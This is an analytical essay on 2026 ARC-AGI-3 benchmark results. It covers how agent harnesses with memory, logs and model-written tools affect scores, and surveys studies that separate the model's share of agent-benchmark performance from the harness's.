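The models could have taken fuller notes, because the original prompt said that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but it didn't suggest using the reply for notes. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that ARC Prize later rewrote the prompt to invite this explicitly. Scores from before and after that change are therefore not strictly comparable.

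### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI connected the same GPT-5.6 Sol to the 25 public games with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. One retained the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other used compaction instead of dropping the oldest messages. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

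The drop in tokens helps explain the higher score. OpenAI reports that with retained reasoning, Sol thought less before each action, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and followed more coherent strategies. If the settings had simply allowed Sol to think more, it should have written more tokens.

OpenAI turned on retained reasoning first and then compaction, and reports that each helped. But it published only the combined score, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the programming interface it recommends. It isn't the only source for the low starting score, though. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a special harness for these games, and their paper, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, also lists 13.33% as Sol's official result on the public set.

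The 38.3% result should be compared with this 13.3%, not with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the semi-private games. Compared with 7.8%, the improvement looks almost fivefold, but it was slightly less than threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* lists the 38.3% alongside both the 7.8% and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score, so it also comes from the semi-private set.

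ARC Prize's descriptions of the two sets don't let us convert one score into the other. The technical report says the public games are easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder. OpenAI didn't report how Sol performed on the semi-private games with the new settings.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's method. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". There was also some doubt about whether the official harness had treated all companies equally, because ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

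### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the context management that the model's developer designed. For Astra, this means retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons:

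| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra almost solved the benchmark with the Provider Adapter, even at the lowest reasoning setting, but its score with the standard harness depended heavily on how much it reasoned. ARC Prize doesn't average its scores over several runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

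The Provider Adapter runs got better results and cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard runs. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter. This agrees with OpenAI's observation that a model wastes much of its effort when it has to reconstruct information it previously had.

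Oddly, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none under the standard harness. A model without private reasoning may reason in its visible reply instead, which the harness can carry forward. At low effort, some of that reasoning may move into the private trace, which is lost. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, and random variation may account for part of the gap.

Astra kept careful notes in a compact notation it invented for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans. For example, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction. Another note lists, in order, the changes to make to two mechanisms. The notes still preserved less of what Astra needed than the Provider Adapter did.

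### Newer models

Newer models show the same gap. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports results for three of them with the standard harness and for two with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* supplies the remaining figure, for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

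ARC Prize doesn't name the harness behind the 97.7%. It is almost certainly the Provider Adapter, because the figures on the same page for the other two models match Faisal's for that harness. The page also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. Smaller models still do badly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%.

The three large models score almost the same when they use the Provider Adapter, but Fable and Argon are more than 30 points apart when they use the standard harness. Fable leads when the models choose their own notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when it uses its developer's context management. The models' ranking on the games therefore depends on what kind of memory they get.

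### Did the harness hide the ability or supply it?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's 99.9% to the harness. The increase from 62.7% did come mainly from the harness, because the weights were the same. But a high score also required a model that could use its memory well, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol played the public games rather than the semi-private ones, but its scores on the two sets were less than six points apart with the official harness, so the choice of games probably doesn't explain why Astra did so much better.

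OpenAI interprets the results to mean that the original harness hid an ability the model already had. This interpretation is most convincing for retained reasoning, because in the ordinary sampling loop everything a model writes stays in its context until the context is full. A harness that deletes the reasoning after each action removes something a bare model would normally have. Keeping the reasoning doesn't give the model new knowledge or additional components.

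Compaction is different, because a bare model with a full context can't replace its own history with a summary and continue. Here the harness makes room for the model to keep playing without losing everything it has learned, though it doesn't supply the rules of the game.

Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published separate scores for the two features. When Astra ran with no reasoning effort, it should have had little or no private reasoning to retain. Its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have helped a great deal. OpenAI's description of Sol suggests that retained reasoning was also important.

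ARC Prize thinks its two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness tests whether a model can learn a game and also choose what to write down for later. The second skill matters outside games, for example when one employee hands a project to another. Fable's lead suggests that the standard harness measures this skill, since models that are nearly equal with the Provider Adapter differ widely without it. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed even with the standard harness.

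For a comparison with people, however, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since people remember their plans from one move to the next without notes. The results with the Provider Adapter show that the strongest models can learn an unfamiliar game. They are better evidence on this question than the results with the standard harness, where a low score could mean either that the model didn't understand the game or that its notes were inadequate.

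It is unclear how much of the original failure came from the harness. Better memory nearly tripled Sol's score, but left it below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average person. The models from March were weaker than Sol, so they would probably have played badly even with their reasoning retained. The three reasoning errors ARC Prize identified may have been real, but its analysis couldn't separate the models' own mistakes from those caused by lost information.

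### Learning without changing weights

Astra learned the games more efficiently than most people, even though its weights didn't change. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A frozen network can therefore learn the rules of a new task while doing it, if "learn" means improving within one task by using stored text.

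Patel was writing about a much longer process. The median human attempt at a game lasted 7.4 minutes, while an employee may need months to become good at a job. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many jobs don't. The scores don't measure whether playing 50 games makes a model better at the next one, which would be closer to what Patel meant by learning on the job.

Patel's complaint about summaries also still holds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that compaction can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In response, OpenAI let Astra keep notes in Codex from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes missed. This addresses Patel's problem without changing the weights. It also avoids the theoretical limit that Cui and colleagues proved for systems that only summarize, at least as long as the storage can grow.

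*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that relies on similar records. Each agent tests its ideas with short series of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that outlast its context. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. One version switched to different weights after six hours, but these came from earlier reinforcement learning, not from the games it was playing.

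None of these experiments compared storing text with updating the model's weights during the task, so they don't show whether updating the weights is necessary or would help. Competitors used such updating, called test-time training, on the earlier ARC puzzles, which show a few solved examples and ask for the answer to a new one. A program adjusts the model's weights during the test, typically using those examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this technique reached 53.5% on the first version of the puzzles in 2024, when models without it did poorly. To test Patel's argument, researchers would have to give agents related work over weeks or months and compare those that only keep records with those whose weights also change.

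## Hand-built pipelines and whose intelligence a result shows

ARC Prize's own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 manage a model's memory but contain no instructions on how to approach a game. Other teams have built harnesses with such instructions, and several score close to 100% on the public games. A skeptic can object that if people divide up the task, choose the tools and supply the strategy, the score measures their intelligence and not the AI's. The same objection applies to MAKER's million correct moves, because people gave the model the rule for choosing each one.

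### How developers can buy skill

The best-known version of this objection predates today's AI agents and comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles. Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and identifies intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. A high score on a task they prepared for is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle one they didn't expect.

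Chess shows why people find this confusing. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help them learn many other things. A chess program can play just as well without being able to learn anything. Chollet argues that the intelligence lay in the researchers' work of creating the program, not in the program itself. He finds the same problem with programs that take human intelligence tests, such as Evans's ANALOGY from the 1960s, which solved geometric analogies. Developers who know what the questions look like can solve the test themselves by working out a general solution and writing it into the code.

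Chollet therefore asks what the developer knew as well as what the system had seen. Suppose a developer notices that several games involve mazes and adds a maze-solving routine to a harness. Solving a maze the model hasn't seen still shows what Chollet calls system-centric generalization, but not developer-aware generalization, which requires a situation new to both the system and its developer. He notes that the two become the same if the developer counts as part of the system. In effect, this adds a unit larger than the scaffolded system, made up of the model, the harness and the people who prepared them.

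The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. The objection to hand-built harnesses depends only on that weaker claim, and it matters only for some purposes. Chollet considers a task score "perfectly appropriate" when doing that task is all anyone wants from the system. For example, a company that just needs its invoices sorted doesn't have to care whether the intelligence involved is the model's or that of the people who built the harness.

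### The replay harness and the Duke harness

ARC Prize illustrated the objection with a harness that replays moves recorded from human players. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the harness scores 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness", apparently the same one, at 95.3%. Such a harness doesn't need a language model, and it is useless on a game that nobody has recorded.

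A less extreme case is a harness from Duke University that let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize had researchers build general harnesses using only three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35 it scored 0% with and without it.

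ARC Prize concludes that the performance of such harnesses on games their designers have seen "does not translate to unseen environments". The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* similarly describes the 97.1% as a result on a known game. But the three games the researchers had used included neither TR87 nor BP35, so a harness helped on one unseen game (TR87) and failed to help on another (BP35).

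BP35 may simply have been too hard for Opus 4.6. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the startup's very different harness for the same model scored 69.2% on TR87 but only 0.2% on BP35. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5, later did better on BP35 with a harness from the same Duke researchers. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs on each. Even with perfect scores on the other 24 games, it would have needed at least 35% on BP35 to reach that average. But Fable could use up to 2,000 actions per game, four times as many as in the paper's main comparison of harnesses. It also came out after the games did, so its training data may have included material about them.

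### Symbolica's day-one score

Symbolica announced its result on March 25, 2026, the day ARC Prize released the games. Its harness scored 36.08% on the public set and completed 113 of 182 levels, costing $1,005. Symbolica compared this with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone, which cost $8,900.

The harness divides the work among several copies of the model. An orchestrator, which never touches the game, assigns work to an Explorer, a Theorist, a Tester and a Solver, which share a database of hypotheses and findings. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, the user lairv passed on Symbolica's statement that the harness wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. A developer who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's toolkit answered that the toolkit is general, but that any use of it needs instructions for the tools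 at hand. The developer saw the aim as giving an agent a good interface "short of telling the agent any solutions".

These statements are compatible, because people can prepare a harness for particular games or for a whole kind of game. ARC Prize calls these task-specific and domain-specific overfitting. Symbolica's scores show little sign of the task-specific kind. Its harness had solved ls20, ft09 and vc33 before the release, yet it averaged 34.0% on those three games and 36.4% on the other 22. The comparison is rough because the games differ in difficulty, but a harness tailored to three games should have done better on them than on the others.

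Chollet's charge is about the domain-specific kind, and he has a good case. Much of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure is the ability to explore an unfamiliar game, form a theory, test it and then act on it. Symbolica's designers wrote that sequence into the harness, so Opus 4.6 didn't have to come up with it. The model still had to work out the rules of each game.

### What a log and thirty lines of advice contribute

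PRO-LONG, the later harness from Duke, gives the model much less direction. It saves every action and every resulting board in a log file, and the model searches this file with ordinary programming tools. The prompt is about 30 lines long. It contains no solutions, but people who knew the benchmark wrote advice into it. They explained that a higher score means a cleared level and that most games limit the number of steps, and they suggested looking for connected shapes and guessing which might be the player, a wall or a goal.

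To find out what the log added, Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with an agent that had the same tools and nearly the same advice but no log. With up to 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it. The advice may have helped both agents, but it can't explain that difference. The tools also mattered. When GPT-5.5 had the log but only a command for reading files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%.

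A harness called WorldModeler supplies far more human strategy. Its prompt of about 600 lines tells the model to write a simulator of each game and keep correcting it. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with it, four points more than with PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. With PRO-LONG, the model sometimes adopted the same strategy without being told to. In m0r0, a maze game with two blocks to steer, it wrote a simulator and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

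Fox and colleagues also tried the log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the attempt. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got that far would go on to win. On the first attempt, the log helped only a little. After five attempts in the same dungeon, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with a log of all its attempts and 13.5% without one. The researchers wrote a new prompt full of NetHack advice and gave it to both agents. A searchable log therefore helps beyond the games the team first developed it for.

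### Strands Agents and the 99.95%

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a still higher score with Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, so it is reporting on its own product. The post says the harness is the one "that developers ship to production every day" and contrasts the result with Opus 5's 30.16%.

The scores in that comparison come from different games as well as different harnesses. The post mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while the 30.16% is the verified score on ARC Prize's semi-private games. Near-perfect scores on the public set were also no longer unusual, as three community leaderboard entries from July 2026 reported between 99.0% and 100%.

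The harness also included parts made for these games, though the toolkit may be general. It turned each board into text, kept a log of the game and asked the model for a list of game actions. The published code takes this design from PRO-LONG. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts in this harness, about 29 per game, so the model evidently did much of the work. But Strands Agents didn't report how Opus 5 performs on the same games without the log, or how the harness performs on hidden games. The 99.95% result therefore shows that Opus 5 can solve the public games with this harness, but not how much the harness helped.

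### Do general tools and teaching count as help?

Defenders of harnesses reply that general-purpose tools contain no knowledge of the task; a text-search command, for example, works equally well on a game log and a novel. Such tools don't guarantee a good score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the games and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored 5.2% on the public set. The leaderboard doesn't list the model used, so the low score could be due to the model or to the way the harness presented the games.

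There is some evidence that general tools also help on games the designers haven't seen. Faisal reports that The Duck won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which uses hidden games. Like the Duke harness, The Duck lets a model write and run Python. Its makers, Tufa Labs, found that the model did worse with hand-crafted tools and better when it improvised. Another prizewinner warned that scores on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly, which is another reason for caution about the 99.95%.

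Another reply is that human experts also use methods that other people invented. Most people learned long division from a teacher, and nobody credits the teacher with their answers. But the pupils had to learn the method, and the same ability to learn will help them with other subjects. Whether a model does anything similar depends on how it is helped. If a prompt describes a strategy in words, the model has to understand it and apply it to the current position, but if ordinary code carries out the strategy, the model contributes nothing to that step.

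The analogy with teaching also doesn't justify comparing a coached model with uncoached people. ARC Prize's human testers received no advice about strategy. The Decoder quotes Chollet's view that general intelligence means facing a new task and solving it independently. In his view, AI will either eventually manage this or always be an automation tool that needs human help with each new task.

### Models that write their own aids

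Chollet's two possibilities leave out the important case of a system that needs a harness but builds it without human help. In *momom2's shortform*, a critic of the benchmark compares disallowing harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 to disallowing chain of thought on the first ARC puzzles. The critic expects the games to become easy once training teaches models to build a harness as the first step of any task.

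Some models already do part of this. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra inside PRO-LONG, Astra wrote different tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, but Astra wrote these tools itself, so they aren't evidence that a human solved the game. Astra also nearly solved the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, which gave it no workspace like PRO-LONG's.

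Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, went further and had a model write the code that checks its own moves. They worked at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had lost many games in a chess competition because it made illegal moves. Those moves accounted for 78% of its losses. Their method works as follows:

1. Flash writes a program that proposes moves and judges whether a move is legal.
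2. The program plays up to ten copies of the game at once, and each copy stops at the first illegal move or crash.
3. Flash receives up to five of the failures and revises the program.
4. A search procedure decides which version to revise next, until the program makes no more illegal moves or time runs out.

The finished programs made no illegal moves in tests on 145 games, although many of these were variants, including nine versions of the number puzzle 2048. With its own checker, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of 16 two-player games.

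Lou and colleagues also had Flash write programs that chose every move in 16 one-player games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. No language model runs while these programs play. They resemble Chollet's chess program, which plays well but can't learn, except that a language model did most of the programming. By Chollet's reasoning, credit for the programs should go to the process that created them, which included both Flash and the search procedure that people designed. That process wasn't very efficient by his standard, since each round allowed up to 10,000 practice moves and the checker for standard chess took 64 revisions.

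*Self-Harness* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a better test of transfer. Three models looked for patterns in their own failures, proposed small changes to their harnesses and kept those that passed a set of tests. Each model did this on three benchmarks, and in all nine cases the final harness also improved results on tasks held back from the process. Those tasks came from the same benchmarks, so they were new examples of the same kinds of work.

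Letting a model build its own aids doesn't always produce a strong result. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model writes its own memories, skills and prompt. The community leaderboard lists the system at 20.5% on the public games, well below several harnesses with more human design.

### Who wrote the strategy, and does it transfer?

To decide whose intelligence a score shows, it helps to ask who wrote the strategy, what they knew about the task, and whether the gain carries over to tasks they hadn't seen. The cases above give quite different answers:

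| Case | Who wrote the strategy | What people knew beforehand | Gain on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay harness | Human players | The exact games | None |
| Duke harness | People chose the search tools, and the model decided how to play | Three of the public games | Large on TR87, none on BP35 |
| Symbolica | People planned the investigation, and the model worked out each game | Three of the public games and the format | Yes, on other public games |
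| PRO-LONG | Mostly the model, with brief human advice | The benchmark and its public games | The log also helped in NetHack |
| Strands Agents | Mostly the model, in a design taken from PRO-LONG | The public games were available | Not reported |
| Astra in PRO-LONG | Astra wrote the solvers | As for PRO-LONG | Not reported with this harness |
| AutoHarness | Flash wrote the code, in a search procedure that people designed | Which games it would face and how to detect illegal moves | Each program serves one game, but the method worked on all 145 |

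The objection fully applies to the replay harness. It applies in part to Symbolica, whose designers supplied a way of investigating games but not the rules of any game. It applies least to the solvers Astra wrote, because no person had worked out that strategy for Astra.

Transfer alone doesn't show who deserves credit for a system's strategy. A conventional chess program can handle positions its programmers never saw, but they still wrote the method. Someone choosing software may need to know only how widely it is useful, which transfer shows. A claim that a model can work out its own approach to an unfamiliar problem depends on both transfer and where the strategy came from.

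The same questions apply to a model without a harness, because developers can also prepare it for a test during training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles, the prompt gave the colors only as numbers and didn't name the benchmark. The model still named the colors in its reasoning and matched them to the right numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

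## Studies that separate the model's share of a score from the harness's

To find out who wrote a strategy, researchers have to examine one system at a time. They can also run several models in several harnesses and calculate how much of the difference in scores is associated with the model and how much with the harness.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses. The scores here are invented:

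| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Model B | 53 | 67 | 60 |
| Average | 46 | 54 | 50 |

Each model's average is 10 points from the overall average of 50, and each harness's average is 4 points from it. If these effects simply added up, model B would score 50 + 10 + 4 = 64 in harness Y. It actually scores 67, and the other three scores also differ from their predicted sums by 3 points. This difference is the effect of the pairing, which statisticians call an interaction. Harness Y raises model B's score by 14 points but model A's by only 2.

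Researchers usually report these effects as shares of the variance, which means squaring them first. The model contributes 10² = 100, the harness 4² = 16 and the pairing 3² = 9. The total is 125, so the model's share is 80%, the harness's is 13% and the pairing's is 7%. Squaring exaggerates the larger effect, so the model's share is more than six times the harness's even though the gap between the models is 2.5 times the gap between the harnesses.

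The calculation needs all four scores. If a leaderboard listed only model A in harness X and model B in harness Y, readers would see a gap of 28 points and couldn't tell that 20 come from the model and 8 from the harness.

The shares also depend on which models are compared. Suppose model C, which scores 51 in harness X and 65 in harness Y, replaces model A. Model B still scores 14 points higher in harness Y than in harness X, but the two models' average scores are now only two points apart, so the harness's share rises from 13% to 98%.

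### Two coding leaderboards

In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Okan Bulut, a measurement researcher at the University of Alberta, separated the model's share from the harness's on public leaderboards. Bulut used 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and estimated each system's ability from the tasks it solved and how hard they were. The model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the pairing of the two for 9%.

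That split is misleading because most of the leaderboard resembles the example with two missing scores. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. For most runs, the data show how well the model and harness did together, and the split between them depends largely on the statistical method's starting assumptions.

Bulut therefore repeated the analysis with only models that ran in at least two harnesses and harnesses that ran at least two models. This left 35 runs across ten models and ten harnesses. The model's share rose to 81%, while the harness's fell to 14% and the pairing's to 5%. With so few runs, the estimates are rough. The plausible range is 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the harness, which just includes the original 38%.

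Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, gives firmer evidence. More than half of its 55 models ran in several harnesses, and most systems attempted each task five times. The split was 88% model, 8% harness (range 4% to 14%) and 4% pairing. Bulut also estimated each model's ability without using any runs from Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness. These estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2, so models that did well in other harnesses generally did well there too.

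Some pairings still made a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with an agent from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. The pairing share also includes chance differences between runs and changes that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as a newer version of the harness. Bulut warns that none of the effects is causal, because the teams that submitted the runs chose their models and harnesses together. If teams with the best engineers also tend to use the strongest models, for example, some of the effect of their engineering could be attributed to the model.

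### An 11-point gain from the harness

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 private scientific tasks, seems to show the opposite. The model HY4 scored 27.3 in the CodeBuddy harness and 38.3 in the DSH harness, a gain of 11.0 points. Changing the model made less difference. HY4 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.0 points when both ran in DSH, and the smaller HY4 Flash by 5.1 when both ran in CodeBuddy.

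The gain from DSH was probably real. Each system attempted every task five times, and HY4 did better with DSH on 42 tasks and worse on ten. Timeouts explain only part of the gain, since a gap of 8.6 points remained among the runs that finished on time. About two of the 11 points gained came from 11 tasks that required planning with specialized tools. HY4 scored zero on those tasks in CodeBuddy.

Even in these comparisons, it is less certain that the harness mattered more than the model. The 95% interval for changing the harness runs from 6.7 to 15.4 points and overlaps the intervals for the two model changes, which reach 10.5 and 9.7. The harness result also comes from only one model and one pair of harnesses. The benchmark's 11 systems scored from 19.8 to 61.3, a much wider gap than any of these, but the highest and lowest systems differ in both model and harness, so their scores can't show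 how much of the gap comes from each.

### The call to disclose harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues make the most general case for the harness's importance in their position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (May 2026). They argue that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores more than the choice among comparable frontier models does, because only the harness can control what the model sees, detect a failed action and feed back a correction. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they argue that it can't make up for a harness that doesn't report them.

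The study tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries or error recovery. The second compressed the context and retried failed tool calls, and the third also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal harness to the third raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the models were never more than 5 points apart in the same harness. Splitting the variation in the published averages as in the invented example attributes about 3% to the model, 88% to the harness and 9% to the pairing of model and harness, nearly the reverse of Bulut's result for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

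But the researchers chose these models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, like models B and C in the example, so the model's share was bound to be small unless the leaderboard was badly wrong. They also designed the harnesses to differ in ways they expected to affect scores. They acknowledge that their ratio isn't universal and that they have no good test of whether models are comparable, since leaderboard scores also depend on harnesses.

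Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the harness having the larger share. They want every agent score to come with a "harness card" that describes seven things:

- where the agent runs and how many steps it may take
- its tools
- how the harness builds and shortens the context
- when it retries or stops
- what it records
- how it checks results
- what it allows the agent to do

To compare models, testers should either run them all in the same harness or vary the harness deliberately, with at least two models in two harnesses.

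Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for disclosure in *When Agents Fail*. They tested four general-purpose harnesses with several models and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. A harness's performance with one model is therefore a poor guide to its performance with another.

### Chance as a fourth share

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran each of five open-weight models in each of five harnesses. The 107 tasks involved clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories, work with clinical data and the use of hospital websites. Each combination attempted every task three times, which let the researchers separate chance variation from the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular harness. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the pairing for 12%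 and chance for 18%.

The shares varied considerably by type of task. In the searches through patient histories, the harness and pairing together accounted for 40%. In the work with clinical data, where systems rarely succeeded, chance accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did. On the patient histories, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness when all five models were included, but less when two of them were left out.

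Harnesses often affected whether a run produced an answer more than how good the answer was. For calculations and patient histories, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated some runs with nothing changed. Of 45 hard software problems, typically 13% were solved in one of two identical runs but not the other. The figure was also 13% when the harness changed, but 26% when the model changed.

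A few pairings stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of problems, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. But with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the hard problems, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies give different answers largely because they compared different things. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included models as far apart in capability as GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the models' effects had a range 5.2 times as wide as the harnesses' effects.

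| Study | Models | Harnesses | What mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55 of varied strength | 45 from public submissions | Model |
| Shi and colleagues | Eight, from small to frontier | One shared harness and each company's own | Model |
| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Five released products | Model, on average |
| Liu and Han | Seven of varied strength | Three released products | Model |
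| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Three with similar leaderboard scores | Three, from minimal to full | Harness |
| *DeltaScience* | HY4 and two models within about six points of it | Two | Harness |

These results are compatible. The choice of model matters more when the models differ widely in strength and the harnesses are all finished products, but the choice of harness can matter more when the models are similar and one harness lacks something important, as it did when ARC-AGI-3's official harness discarded the models' reasoning. A company choosing among three similar models may therefore gain more from improving its harness, even though the model accounts for most of the differences on a public leaderboard.

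### What this means for claims about bare models

Every run in these studies used a harness, so the shares of variance describe differences between systems that all had one. They don't show how a model would score without a harness. If every harness can run code, that ability contributes nothing to the variance, however much it helps. A harness share of 8% therefore doesn't mean that the model alone would keep 92% of its score.

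Wang and colleagues built an experimental harness and switched off one function at a time. When it stopped summarizing old text, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on the hospital websites fell from 44% to about 5%, because the record of the work exceeded the input limit in 67 of 72 runs. The researchers had set this limit low to make summaries necessary. If every harness in a comparison summarized equally well, the harness's share of the score wouldn't reflect how much the model relied on summaries.

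These studies do provide evidence against the view that agents have improved mainly through their harnesses. Marcus credited Claude Code's success to its hand-written symbolic parts. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard problems in Claude Code and 37 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context. On 391 other problems, Claude Code led by two points, which could be due to chance. For this model and this kind of work, most of Claude Code's extra features added little to the success rate. But mini-SWE-agent still ran the model's commands and returned the results, so these tests don't show how the model would do without a harness.

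A leaderboard can also rank complete systems reliably without reliably ranking the models inside them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how dependable the rankings on nine agent benchmarks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model figures by at most about 0.10. Most of these benchmarks used only two harnesses, and more tasks can't show how the models would perform in others.

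In extreme cases, an agent score contains no information about the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the scoring program checked only the format of the records, not whether they were correct. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left retries, duplicate removal and submission to the models and compared the records with the correct ones, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

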